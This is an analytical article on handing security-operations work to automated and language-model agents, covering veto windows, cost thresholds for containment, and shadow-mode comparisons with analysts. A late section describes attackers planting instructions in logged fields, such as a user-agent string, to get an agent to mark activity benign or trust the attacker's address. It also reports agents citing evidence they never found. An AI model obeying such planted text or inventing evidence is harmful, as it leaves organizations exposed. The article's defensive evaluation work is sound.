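Rapid7 has given customers a limited time to veto containment. In one case it describes, malware had changed a customer's Windows registry to restart at each login. An analyst identified the malware and started workflows to quarantine the computer and disable the user's account. Containment was to begin after a ten-minute grace period for the customer to acknowledge. Under the older version of the service, customers could speed up the action or cancel it.

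Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles*, had 12 participants search for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The participants worked by hand, with software that needed their consent to act, or with software that acted unless they stopped it. For some of them, 5% of the software's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Participants performed clearly better with the software that needed their consent than with either of the other arrangements. A likely reason it worked better than the software they could only stop is that people are more likely to look at a suggestion when they have to approve it.

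That is a reason to prefer approval during a staffed shift. But the experiment had only 12 participants, so the result is suggestive at best, and it did not test what happens when the operator is away.

### When silence should mean act

The earlier inequality assumed that someone would answer. When nobody does, a real attack keeps doing damage until someone arrives. Let *L* be this extra loss from waiting, and let *C* now be the loss from a wrong action until someone undoes it. *p* is still the probability of a real attack.

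With *L* in place of *D*, acting is better when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss if the attack is real and that waiting costs nothing if it isn't.

Suppose isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs $2,000 in lost work and help-desk time, and leaving a real attacker on it until morning costs an extra $50,000. Isolation is then justified when the chance of a real attack is above 2,000 / 52,000, or about 4%. An alert that is wrong nine times out of ten still has a 10% chance of being right, so the laptop should be isolated if nobody answers.

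Disconnecting the central login server by mistake would stop the whole company from working. If that mistake costs $200,000 and the loss from waiting, *L*, is again $50,000, the threshold is 200,000 / 250,000, or 80%. An alert with an even chance of being real would therefore justify acting on the laptop but waiting longer on the server. In practice, *L* would often be larger for a login server too, because an intruder who controls it can reach almost everything else. If *L* were $800,000, the threshold would fall to 20%.

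No single rule for unanswered requests suits both the laptop and the server. Always letting requests expire will leave attackers on laptops, while Sophos's fallback authorizes action on the server as well as the laptop. Sophos's analysts can partly make up for this by using their judgment, isolating the laptop and trying something milder on the server. An automated system needs a separate threshold for each machine written into its rules.

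The formula also shows why a team might ask first and act later. Ten minutes without a reply make the expected wait longer, even though they add no information about the alert. Suppose an attacker on the laptop does $100 of damage a minute, and the agent asks for approval at 11:30 p.m. If the on-call analyst normally answers within ten minutes, waiting costs at most $1,000, and the threshold for acting without an answer is 2,000 / 3,000, or 67%. By 11:40 nobody has replied, and the next shift starts at 8 a.m. The expected wait is now 500 minutes, so *L* is $50,000 and the threshold falls to 4%. If the alert has a 30% chance of being real, the agent should wait at 11:30 and isolate the laptop at 11:40.

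This suggests basing the timeout on the team's own response times. If analysts who answer nearly always do so within eight minutes, a 60-minute timeout gives the attacker another 52 minutes for very little benefit. Sophos's contact list serves a similar purpose without a timer, because a quick reply is unlikely once the last contact has failed to answer.

### Time limits and unwatched vetoes

The cost *C* accumulates until someone undoes the action, so it depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake. Some actions are also hard to undo. Sophos's list includes reconnecting an isolated computer and enabling a disabled account, but not restoring a deleted file.

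A time limit on the action, like the one on Microsoft's automatic isolation, limits *C*. Suppose the $200,000 for the login server assumes eight hours offline at $25,000 an hour. If the isolation ends automatically after one hour, a mistake costs $25,000. With *L* still at $50,000, the threshold drops from 80% to 33%.

That assumes one hour of isolation prevents the entire loss, as it might if the attack depended on a single download. A patient intruder will still be there when the server reconnects. If the $50,000 of damage would have been spread evenly over the eight hours, one hour of isolation prevents only $6,250 of it. The threshold is then 25,000 / 31,250, or 80% again, because shortening the isolation reduced its cost and benefit in the same proportion. A time limit helps most when the first hour matters more than the later ones, or when someone will use that hour to investigate.

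A veto window is supposed to lower the cost of mistakes in another way, by letting a person cancel wrong actions before they happen. If someone cancels a share *v* of them in time, the average cost of a wrong action falls to (1 − *v*) × *C*. When nobody is watching, *v* is zero and the cost is still *C*. The system is then fully autonomous, but the window still delays its response to every real attack.

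On the laptop, where an attacker does $100 of damage a minute, a ten-minute window costs $1,000 in each real attack. If half of the alerts are real, the window is worth its cost only if someone cancels at least half of the mistaken isolations. A team can estimate that share from its records by counting how many of the isolations it later reversed could have been cancelled during the window, and how many were. If the night shift has never cancelled one, the team can isolate immediately at night, or require approval again for the more expensive actions and pay someone to answer the phone.

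## Language-model agents run alongside analysts

Any rule for acting on an unanswered request depends on *p*, the chance that the alert is a real attack. If a language-model agent judged the alert, *p* depends on how often that agent is right about similar alerts. A SOC can measure this by running the agent in shadow mode on the alerts its analysts are handling. Since 2025, vendors, companies and universities have published several comparisons between automated systems and analysts. Most tested how well the system sorted alerts, and few tested whether it would disconnect the right machine.

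### Setting up a shadow run

Suppose a SOC wants to test an agent on suspicious sign-ins. Each alert goes into the analysts' queue as usual, and a copy goes to the agent. The agent can search logs and look up addresses, but it cannot close the ticket or disable the account. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) gave an agent at a university SOC this kind of read-only access in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, so a faulty run wasted one investigation and left the SOC's systems unchanged.

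The comparison then takes five steps:

1. The agent's verdict goes into a log that the analysts cannot open, along with the evidence it used, the action it would have taken, the target and the time.
2. An analyst works through the alert without the agent's help and records a verdict and an action.
3. Once the analyst has closed the ticket, software compares the two records.
4. If they disagree, a third person decides which was right, preferably without knowing which answer came from the agent.
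5. The team counts the results separately for each type of alert.

The third person is necessary because analysts make mistakes too. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports an experiment in which professional analysts working without AI called about 35% of harmless emails malicious. A team that counted all the resulting disagreements as the agent's errors would badly underrate it. The third person should also check a random sample of cases where the agent and the analyst agreed, since both can make the same mistake, especially if the agent learned from the analysts' past decisions.

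The results of a shadow run apply only to the version of the agent that the team tested. In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses et al., 2026), two language models drafted response plans for real incidents. When the researchers added the SOC's approval rules to the instructions, the share of plans that broke those rules rose from 36% to 87% for one model and fell from 54% to 47% for the other. A team that edits the agent's instructions halfway through a shadow run should therefore start counting again.

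### Why the analyst should not see the agent's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in fields from aviation to medical diagnosis. In a shadow run, this bias would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

Bono, who works at Microsoft, measured the effect in phishing triage by randomly dividing 167 outside analysts into three groups. Each analyst received 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict on each email and its reasons. The third received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

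The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono attached a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation to a malicious email in each queue. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who worked without AI.

Suppose an agent misses 100 attacks during a trial. At those rates, analysts would contradict it on 83 of them if they could not see its answers, but on only 54 if they could. Showing analysts the answers would raise the agreement rate because they would catch fewer of the agent's mistakes.

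The group working without AI received the emails in random order, which may explain part of the gap. Bono had also told the analysts who saw the verdicts that 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct, which gave them a reason to defer. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, seeing its verdict made no significant difference. The bias therefore mainly led analysts to overlook attacks the agent had missed, which are the errors a SOC most needs to find.

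Bono concludes instead that the agent should close emails it considers harmless, because analysts who see its verdict add little. That is reasonable if the only alternative is to have analysts review the emails with the verdict visible. But in Microsoft's internal measurements, the agent caught only about 80% of malicious emails, and with automatic closing nobody in the SOC would look at the other 20%.

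A small SOC can keep the comparison independent without separate analysts if each analyst records a verdict before opening the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they decide before seeing it. The analyst could then correct any oversight before closing the ticket, but the team would count only the first verdict in the comparison. This procedure saves no investigation time, so once the agent is in regular use, the SOC might follow it for only a random tenth of alerts.

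### Vendors' systems and their own analysts

CrowdStrike (2025) reports that its triage agent, part of the Charlotte AI product, has over 98% "decision accuracy" on alerts from computers, accounts and cloud services. A footnote defines this as the agent's rate of agreement with decisions made by Falcon Complete, the company's managed-response team. CrowdStrike trained the agent on that team's past decisions, and the team's analysts review and score the agent's output in their daily work.

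Falcon Complete therefore supplied the training examples, the correct answers and the later corrections. If its analysts routinely overlook some kind of attack, an agent that also overlooks it is scored as correct. An agent that consistently copies experienced analysts is still useful, particularly to a customer who has none. But CrowdStrike doesn't say how many alerts it tested or whether the analysts decided before seeing the agent's answer. It also doesn't say how much of the remaining 2% was missed attacks and how much was harmless alerts that the agent escalated. The 98% figure covers closing harmless alerts and confirming attacks, but not choosing a response.

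CrowdStrike expects accurate triage to let customers make their detectors more sensitive, since the agent can handle the extra noise. The agent would then receive more faint and ambiguous signals, and it might agree with analysts less often on those.

Sophos has published much more about an older kind of system. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a statistical classifier, not a language model, that predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation. It relies mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts over the previous day, week and month. The system closes the alert if the predicted chance is low enough.

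In six months of live use, the classifier processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. To measure that rate, Sophos kept sending analysts a sample of the alerts that the system would otherwise have closed. The sample drew on every category of alert, including rare ones. Sophos can therefore keep comparing the system with analysts on a small scale after giving it authority to close alerts. The sample also supplies human decisions for training, so the classifier doesn't learn from its own closures. The system normally shows analysts its score, so a team that copies this design should hide the score on the sampled alerts.

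The error rate is less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same incident also set off another alert that the system forwarded. Both exceptions happened because the classifier had learned from alerts that analysts had mislabeled.

This is good evidence about closing harmless alerts, but the classifier was much less reliable when it had to classify every alert. On past data, with a 50% probability cutoff, it flagged 78% of the alerts that analysts had investigated, and 21% of the alerts it flagged had not led to an investigation. Sophos keeps the error rate low in live use by using the classifier to close only the alerts it scores as very unlikely to matter.

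### One company's results by alert type

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, tested a language-model agent on four types of alert from a large company's SOC. The agent follows written triage instructions, which software revises by comparing the agent's decisions with the analysts'. For each type, the software worked from 100 earlier alerts and accepted a version of the instructions only if the agent missed none of the threats among them. If no version passed, that type of alert would stay with the analysts. The researchers then tested the accepted version on 150 later alerts.

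Analysts had decided these cases in their ordinary work, so the agent could not influence their decisions. Chen and colleagues treated those decisions as the correct answers but acknowledged that these reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk. The percentages below are averages over three runs, and the last column is calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

| Alert type | Threats among the 150 later alerts | Threats the agent escalated | Harmless alerts the agent closed |
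|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Theft of password hashes | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The agent escalated about 92% of the threats across all four types. Every miss involved suspicious programs. The agent overlooked roughly 12 of the 60 threats of that type, though it had missed none in the earlier alerts. A team that kept separate records for each type could leave alerts about suspicious programs to analysts and continue testing the agent on the others. The perfect score on attackers' servers is weak evidence because it is based on only five threats.

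### A field study in a university SOC

Two of the researchers behind the university study worked as analysts in the SOC during a 14-month project and built an agent that investigates alerts and drafts the closing report. Other analysts could choose to use it, and six of them ran 108 live tickets through it between late April and the end of July 2026. According to Banstola and colleagues, the six analysts reused at least part of the draft on 91% of tickets, agreed with the verdict on 67% and kept the recommendation on 69%.

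The agent ran in recommend-only mode. The researchers acknowledge that analysts who had read the agent's draft were not independent judges of its accuracy. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, so they may have picked ones they expected it to handle well.

The 69% overstates how often the analysts accepted a proposed action, because it includes 38 tickets on which the agent judged the activity benign and recommended no action. On the other 70, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times, or 51%. In two cases they deleted it only because someone had already disabled the account or blocked the traffic. They never added an action, so by their standards, when the agent erred, it usually recommended too much.

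Much of the disagreement arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the agent lacked. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same tunneling service, which gives outside access to a program running on someone's own computer. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but none of the agent's data sources recorded this. On seven other tickets, the agent judged the activity malicious and the analyst judged it benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear mistake by the agent and the rest judgment calls.

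### What practitioners hand over first

Security managers tend to start with the most repetitive work. Sacra's *Avoiding Incorrect Decisions in SOC Automation* summarizes an interview with the security chief of a Fortune 500 company. The company's agent compares new alerts with old ones and marks likely duplicates and false alarms. A person still decides whether to close or escalate each alert. The team logs the agent's recommendations and checks them against past decisions. Sacra expects the next step to be letting the agent dispose of routine noise by itself.

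Duplicate alerts are a sensible first choice because the original alert is still there for an analyst to judge. But two alerts about the same malware on different laptops may mean the attack is spreading, so the agent should have to match the machine and the account as well as the type of alert before it calls an alert a duplicate.

Mitiga's *Autonomy Is Earned, Not Installed* (2026) recommends granting trust separately for detecting attacks, gathering context, connecting related events, recommending actions and taking them. Its author previously led a security organization at Intuit, where agents brought the quickest benefits by taking over repetitive work in the middle of that sequence. The column advises keeping an agent in recommend-only mode until the team knows how quickly it can reverse a wrong action and who will be called about it.

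Some analysts doubt that agents can do much beyond routine work. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one analyst thought language models would handle only repetitive first-level alerts, because they could not recognize kinds of alerts that were absent from their training. Another had tried a model for triage and found it too generic for customers' particular systems.

### Fast verdicts on thin evidence

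An agent may close an alert quickly because it has looked at very little. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of which came from an attack. Each agent started with one alert and had to search the logs for everything else. The study compared five common ways of organizing a language-model agent's work, and even the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

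The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing had happened, though it may only mean that they searched the wrong hour or machine. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Having an agent review its own decision did not help. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 correct ones into errors.

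Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One agent proposes a verdict, and a second challenges it without access to the first agent's reasoning. A third weighs the evidence and can ask for another round of searches. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five common designs.

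The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of websites for hidden pages or known weaknesses, and only two came from an intruder gaining higher privileges. The experiment shows that agents can stop searching too soon, but it does not measure how often they would miss the later, more dangerous stages of an intrusion.

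In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that fast verdicts need stronger evidence. In that attack, discovered in 2023, intruders hid malware in a genuine update to a widely used phone application. An agent that checked only the vendor's name and digital signature would have found nothing wrong.

The log of a shadow run should therefore include every search and its result, so that the third person can check whether the results support the verdict. At the university SOC, the agent once named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. A team could count such verdicts as unsupported even when they turn out to be right.

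### From judging alerts to choosing a response

Most of the published evidence is about triage, with little on containment. None of the comparisons below is clearly a live trial in which analysts worked without seeing the system's answers.

| Comparison | Cases | What the system had to do | Could analysts see its answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Not stated | Close or escalate alerts | They review its output in daily work |
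| Turcotte and colleagues | About 3.1 million alerts | Close harmless alerts | It normally shows them a score |
| Chen and colleagues | 600 later alerts | Close or escalate alerts | No, they had already decided |
| Banstola and colleagues | 108 tickets | Give a verdict and recommend an action | Yes |
| Barbieri and colleagues | 200 incidents | Choose a response | No, they had already acted |

The most direct evidence on responses comes from Barbieri and colleagues, who tested two models on closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC. The models could choose from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating the machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring the machine. Each model wrote two plans per incident, one with the approval rules in its instructions and one without. The plans covered 74% to 81% of the actions that analysts had recorded,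 depending on the model and the instructions.

Part of this overlap arose because the analysts' responses were so alike. The published counts imply that the analysts isolated a machine in 191 of the 200 incidents, and the models proposed isolation in about 94% of their plans for those cases. For the other nine incidents, the models proposed isolation in 35 of 36 plans. They apparently recommended it almost regardless of the case, so their agreement with the analysts is poor evidence that they can identify cases where a machine should stay connected.

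The models also left out the password reset in about two thirds of the plans for incidents where analysts had done one. Under those plans, an intruder with a stolen administrator password could have returned through another machine. The models proposed restoring the machine in 431 of the 800 plans. No analyst had recorded doing this, and it can destroy evidence if done too early. The analysts' recorded response is not necessarily the best one, and nobody carried out the models' plans, so the study can't show which would have worked better.

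Good triage results don't justify letting an agent contain threats, because the two tasks call for different kinds of caution. A cautious triage agent escalates whenever it is unsure, and an unnecessary escalation takes an analyst a few minutes to review. In the test on stolen password hashes, the agent that Chen and colleagues built escalated all 19 threats, but about 69 of the 88 alerts it escalated were harmless. That is safe for triage, but if the agent had isolated a computer for each of those alerts, nearly four in five isolations would have been mistakes.

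Containment also depends on facts that a triage verdict leaves out. An agent may correctly judge a sign-in malicious but isolate the victim's laptop when the intruder is using the password from another machine. It may choose the right machine but not know that a hospital ward depends on it. An agent that is supposed to stop a fast attack also has to act on what it can find in the first minute, whereas an analyst may reach the correct verdict after an hour of searching.

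A shadow run can provide some of this evidence if analysts record what action they would take, on which machine or account, and when, including cases where they would leave everything connected. The third person can then separately count correct verdicts that came with the wrong target or action, and ask each machine's users what isolating it at that moment would have interrupted.

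## What a 90% agreement threshold can and cannot show

At the end of a shadow run, the team has to decide whether the agent's record is good enough for it to act alone. Few companies publish a threshold for that decision, but UnderDefense, which sells an AI-driven SOC backed by human analysts, does. Its *The Complete AI SOC Implementation Guide* (2026) requires an agent to agree with human decisions more than 90% of the time over 30 to 60 days before it gets any autonomy. The agent may then block known malicious addresses and quarantine confirmed malware on its own. The guide also requires human approval for every containment decision that a language model proposes, so it is unclear how much authority an agent gains by passing.

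### The published figures

UnderDefense does not state whether an agent must reach 90% agreement separately for each type of alert. Prasetya, in *Agentic SOC in 2026*, interprets the rule as requiring this, and a team should apply it that way. In Prasetya's example, an agent agrees with analysts on 98% of alerts about impossible travel (sign-ins from two distant places) but on only 60% of alerts about data leaks. If four fifths of the alerts concerned travel and the rest data leaks, the agent's overall score would be just over 90%, and a threshold applied to that score would also give it authority over data leaks.

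UnderDefense's later guides vary the rule. In *AI SOC Analyst* (2026), the shadow phase lasts four weeks and ends at 90% agreement on verdicts, after which the agent may carry out containment actions that can do little damage. *Deploying an AI SOC* (2026) replaces the percentage with 5 to 15 repeated tests for each detection. The 90% rule sets no minimum number of cases and no limit on missed attacks.

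Other companies publish results without saying what threshold they required. Salesforce's triage agent reached roughly 95% agreement with analysts on past cases before the company put it into production, according to Mor Levi, who runs threat detection and response there. Levi says people still handle cases where the agent has low confidence.

Elastic, a search and security software company, compares its agents' verdicts with the reasons its analysts give for closing cases. The two matched 92% of the time, up from 60%. But the analysts see the verdict first, and one button closes the case and marks the AI correct, so the 92% partly measures how readily analysts accept the AI's verdict. The agents also read how analysts closed alerts from the same detection rule over the previous 30 days. In Elastic's example, a rule fired 50 times and 48 of the alerts were false positives. An agent that always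 answered "false positive" would be right on 96% of those alerts without investigating any of them.

Abnormal AI's *Autonomous SOC* (2026) recommends the same path from shadow mode to autonomy but gives no number at all.

| Company | Agreement with analysts | Requirement or result? | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnderDefense, March guide | Over 90% for 30 to 60 days | Requirement | Takes low-risk response actions |
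| UnderDefense, June guide | 90% after four weeks | Requirement | Contains threats where little can go wrong |
| Salesforce | About 95% on past cases | Result | Triages alerts, with people handling doubtful ones |
| Elastic | 92% on live cases | Result | Gives a verdict that analysts can accept with one click |
| Abnormal AI | None stated | Neither | Proposes actions for approval |

A 90% threshold screens out poor agents. Elastic's agent would have failed it at 60%, when analysts had stopped reading the summaries because so many were wrong. The threshold is also fairly informative when real attacks are common. In the phishing test by Chen and colleagues, 66 of 150 alerts were threats, so an agent that closed every alert would have agreed with the analysts only 56% of the time.

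### Agreement when attacks are rare

Most alert queues are very different from that phishing test. According to Tsegai and colleagues, analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises.

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 100 of which are real attacks, and its analysts judge every alert correctly. An agent that closes every alert would agree with the analysts on the 9,900 harmless ones, so its agreement rate would be 99% even though it missed every attack. A 90% threshold would allow 1,000 disagreements, ten times the number of attacks.

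UnderDefense's own illustration has the same problem. It describes a typical night in which the AI closes 844 of 847 alerts and passes three to people, including one involving a stolen password. An agent that closed all 847 would have matched 99.6% of those decisions.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic devised by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Let *A* be the observed agreement and *E* the agreement to expect if the agent and the analysts each closed their usual share of alerts but chose them independently. Then

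kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agent that closes every alert will match the analysts on 99% of them, whichever 99% the analysts close, so *A* and *E* are both 0.99 and kappa is 0.

Kappa exposes the useless agent, but it can rank useful ones badly. Compare two more agents on the same 10,000 alerts:

| Agent | Attacks missed, of 100 | Harmless alerts flagged, of 9,900 | Agreement | Kappa |
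|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Cautious | 5 | 495 | 95.0% | 0.26 |
| Quiet | 50 | 10 | 99.4% | 0.62 |

The quiet agent scores better on both agreement and kappa, although it misses half of the attacks. Both measures give missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, and false alarms can easily outnumber attacks.

Which agent is better depends on what it is allowed to do. For triage, most SOCs would prefer the cautious one. But if it isolated a machine for each alert it flagged, only 95 of its 590 isolations would be justified, a precision of 16%. In the earlier laptop example, a wrong isolation cost $2,000 and an attacker left in place until morning cost $50,000. At those rates, the cautious agent's mistakes would cost about $1.2 million and the quiet agent's about $2.5 million. For login servers, where a wrong isolation cost $200,000, the totals would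 be about $99 million and $4.5 million. A team therefore needs to count missed attacks and wrong actions separately for each action class.

UnderDefense's best published result comes from a two-week trial described in *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents* (2026). A customer's analysts and the AI worked through the same 12,000 investigations and agreed on 99.3%. How good that result is depends on how many of the investigations were false positives. The company's system normally closes at least 95% of investigations as false positives, so if the mix of alerts was typical, 99.3% is much better than closing everything would have achieved. If both sides closed about 95% in this trial, kappa would be about 0.93.

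But 0.7% of 12,000 is 84 disagreements, and UnderDefense does not report how many were attacks the agent closed and how many were harmless alerts it escalated. Suppose the analysts agreed with 600 other escalations. The agent then missed 84 of the 684 attacks the analysts caught, or 12%, if every disagreement was an attack it closed, and none if every one was a harmless alert. The company warns that percentages mislead when attacks are rare and suggests reporting false alarms per shift. That would measure how much work the agent creates for analysts but not how many attacks it closes.

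### How many faultless cases are enough

Suppose an agent proposes isolating 120 laptops during a shadow run, and every proposal turns out to be right. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *e* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.

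Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) ≈ −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, and therefore

*e* ≈ 3 / *n*.

For 120 cases, the limit is 2.5%, because an agent that wrongly isolates one laptop in 40 would still handle 120 cases without a mistake about 5% of the time.

The table shows how long a team would have to wait for each level of evidence if the agent proposed isolating ten laptops a week and two servers a month.

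| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Time needed for laptops | Time needed for servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 11 days | 7 months |
| 50 | 6% | 5 weeks | 2 years |
| 120 | 2.5% | 12 weeks | 5 years |
| 300 | 1% | 7 months | 12 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 years | 125 years |

A SOC that wanted to confirm for itself the 99% precision Microsoft reports for Defender's containment would need about 300 correct isolations in a row. With one mistake, it would need about 475 cases. UnderDefense's 30 to 60 days would supply 43 to 86 laptop cases. If all of them were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be 7% after 30 days or 3.5% after 60. The same period would supply only two to four server cases, which is almost no evidence. Shadow mode may never produce enough cases of a rare action class to justify autonomy, so a team would have to keep requiring approval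 for it or find evidence elsewhere.

For missed attacks, *n* is the number of real attacks, however many alerts the agent processed. An agent that caught all 100 attacks among the 10,000 alerts would have a miss rate below about 3%. The shortcut is too rough for only five attacks, as in Chen and colleagues' test on attackers' servers. Even if the agent catches all five, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the miss rate.

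The cases also have to be independent, and alerts often aren't. If 300 alerts come from 30 incidents, and the agent is always right or wrong about a whole incident, the team effectively has 30 cases and a limit of about 10%. For example, an agent would probably make the same decision on all 15 of the university SOC's alerts about one tunneling service.

The repeated tests that UnderDefense recommends address a different uncertainty. A language model may answer differently each time it sees the same alert, so the company is right to treat a single success as possible luck. Fifteen correct runs of one test show that the agent handles that case fairly consistently, but they are little evidence of how it would handle another.

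Splitting the record into smaller groups also leaves fewer cases in each. Elastic sells a feature that closes alerts automatically when the agent is confident enough, and customers set the required confidence and choose which detection rules take part. Before setting that level, a customer should check how often verdicts at each confidence level are right. If 300 cases without an error are spread evenly over ten levels, each level has only 30, and the upper limit on its error rate is about 10%. In its own SOC, Elastic examined accuracy by confidence level and let AI close 12% of cases by itself.

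### Promotion at the first passing score

A team that keeps checking the agreement rate and promotes the agent as soon as it passes will sometimes promote it because of a lucky month. Suppose an agent's true agreement rate is 85%. UnderDefense considers an agent underperforming if its rate is below that after 90 days. If the team compares 50 cases a month and requires more than 90% agreement, the agent needs at least 46 matches to pass. It has an 11% chance of passing in any one month and about a 51% chance of passing at least once in six months.

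When the agent passes, its record for that month will show at least 92% agreement. Its performance will appear to decline after promotion, even though the agent hasn't changed. Checking a rolling 30-day average every morning would make a lucky pass even more likely.

Restarting the count after each mistake has the same flaw. An agent that gets 2.5% of cases wrong will take about 800 cases on average to get 120 right in a row. A team that waited for such a run would eventually promote almost any agent.

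Choosing the best of several versions of an agent can also inflate its agreement rate. This may be one reason the agent Chen and colleagues tested did worse on later alerts about suspicious programs than on earlier ones.

The simplest correction is to set the number of cases before the shadow run starts and judge the score only when all of them are complete. A team that wants to watch the score during the run can start a second test after the first pass and base promotion on the new cases alone. It can also use statistical methods designed for repeated checks, which require stronger evidence to stop early.

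### Analysts who disagree with each other

The earlier calculation assumed perfect analysts. If two analysts are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of cases. An agent as good as the analysts would therefore barely pass UnderDefense's test, and an agent that never made a mistake would agree with them on 95% of cases.

An agent that has learned to make the same mistakes as the analysts could agree with them 100% of the time while being right 95% of the time. Elastic instructs its agent to treat the analyst's closing reason as the truth, which encourages this copying.

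A team can find out what agreement rate to expect by having two analysts independently judge the same 200 alerts. If they agree on 88%, a 90% requirement for the agent makes little sense. The team should first find out why the analysts disagree. One may know something about the network that the other doesn't, or the SOC may never have decided whether, for example, an employee's unauthorized remote-access program counts as an attack.

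### Consequences that never happen in shadow mode

In shadow mode, only the analyst's choices take effect, so when the agent would have chosen differently, the team can't observe what its choice would have led to. Suppose the agent would have isolated an engineer's laptop at 2:11 a.m., and the analyst closes the alert as harmless at 2:40. The team can count this as a wrong isolation, and the engineer may be able to say roughly what it would have interrupted. But the team can't learn how long the engineer would have needed to reach the help desk, or whether an unfinished software release would have broken something for customers.

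The same gap makes it hard to tell how much damage a missed attack would have done. If the analyst isolates a laptop that the agent would have left online, the attack ends there. Without the isolation, the malware might have spread to 40 machines by morning, or it might have failed on its own. Either case counts as one missed attack. Even when the agent and the analyst agree on isolation, nobody learns what damage acting 29 minutes earlier would have prevented. For the same reason, it was hard to assess Darktrace's claim that a block at 6:36 would have prevented an attack.

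Some mistakes are discovered only after the shadow run ends. If the agent and the analyst both dismiss an intruder's first sign-in, the log records agreement. If discovery takes 14 days, the median in Mandiant's cases, many attacks that began in the second half of a 30-day run would still be undiscovered when it ended. A team can reduce the problem by waiting several weeks before calculating the final score and by correcting old verdicts when an investigation traces an intrusion to a closed alert.

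### Attackers and updates change the odds

Attackers gain nothing by fooling an agent that cannot act, but they have a reason to try once it can close alerts. An attacker can write instructions into data that the SOC will record, such as a browser's user-agent string, and hope that the language model follows them. UnderDefense describes planted instructions to mark the activity benign. In an example from Prasetya, the instructions are to treat the attacker's address as a trusted internal scanner and suppress further alerts about it. A shadow run in which nobody tried this provides no evidence of how the agent would respond.

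Attackers may also learn which behavior leads to isolation and avoid it. The 3/*n* rule holds only if future cases resemble past ones, so it cannot account for attackers who adapt.

For the same reason, an agent's old record is weaker evidence after an update, even if the model stays the same. Elastic raised its agents' accuracy from 60% to 92% without changing the model, mainly by giving them more information about each alert. Accuracy could presumably fall as far just as easily if a source of information stopped working. Elastic's agents also receive new closing notes every day, so their behavior may shift without a formal update.

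After an update, a team can run the old and new versions on the same saved cases to see how far the old version's record still applies. Suppose the old version's error rate had an upper limit of 1%, and the two versions give identical answers in 600 representative cases. The new version then differs from the old on fewer than about 0.5% of such cases, so its error rate is below about 1.5%, with slightly less confidence than before. If the two versions often differ, the old record no longer helps much.

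### Planted attacks and replayed incidents

Planted attacks supply the real positives that an ordinary shadow run lacks. A SOC that sees one real credential theft a month would wait more than eight years for 100, but a testing team might stage that many in a few weeks. If the agent recognized all of them, its miss rate on similar attacks would be below about 3%. During setup, UnderDefense runs simulated intrusions called "Ransomware Monkey" to check that its detection rules fire. The same exercise could also test how the agent handles the resulting alerts.

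The limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of. One hundred variations on the same password theft may be little more informative than one, and an agent may recognize a popular testing tool without recognizing an intruder. The testers should use several methods, spread the tests over normal working hours, and avoid names or accounts that mark the activity as a test. They also need a way to tell the analysts promptly that an attack is fake, so that they don't shut down a real server because of it.

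Some planted attacks will not trigger an alert. UnderDefense describes an organization that tested its previous security provider with a simulated full intrusion, including data theft, and received no alerts. An agent that starts work when an alert arrives would have had nothing to judge. Such attacks should be counted separately, because better triage would not catch them.

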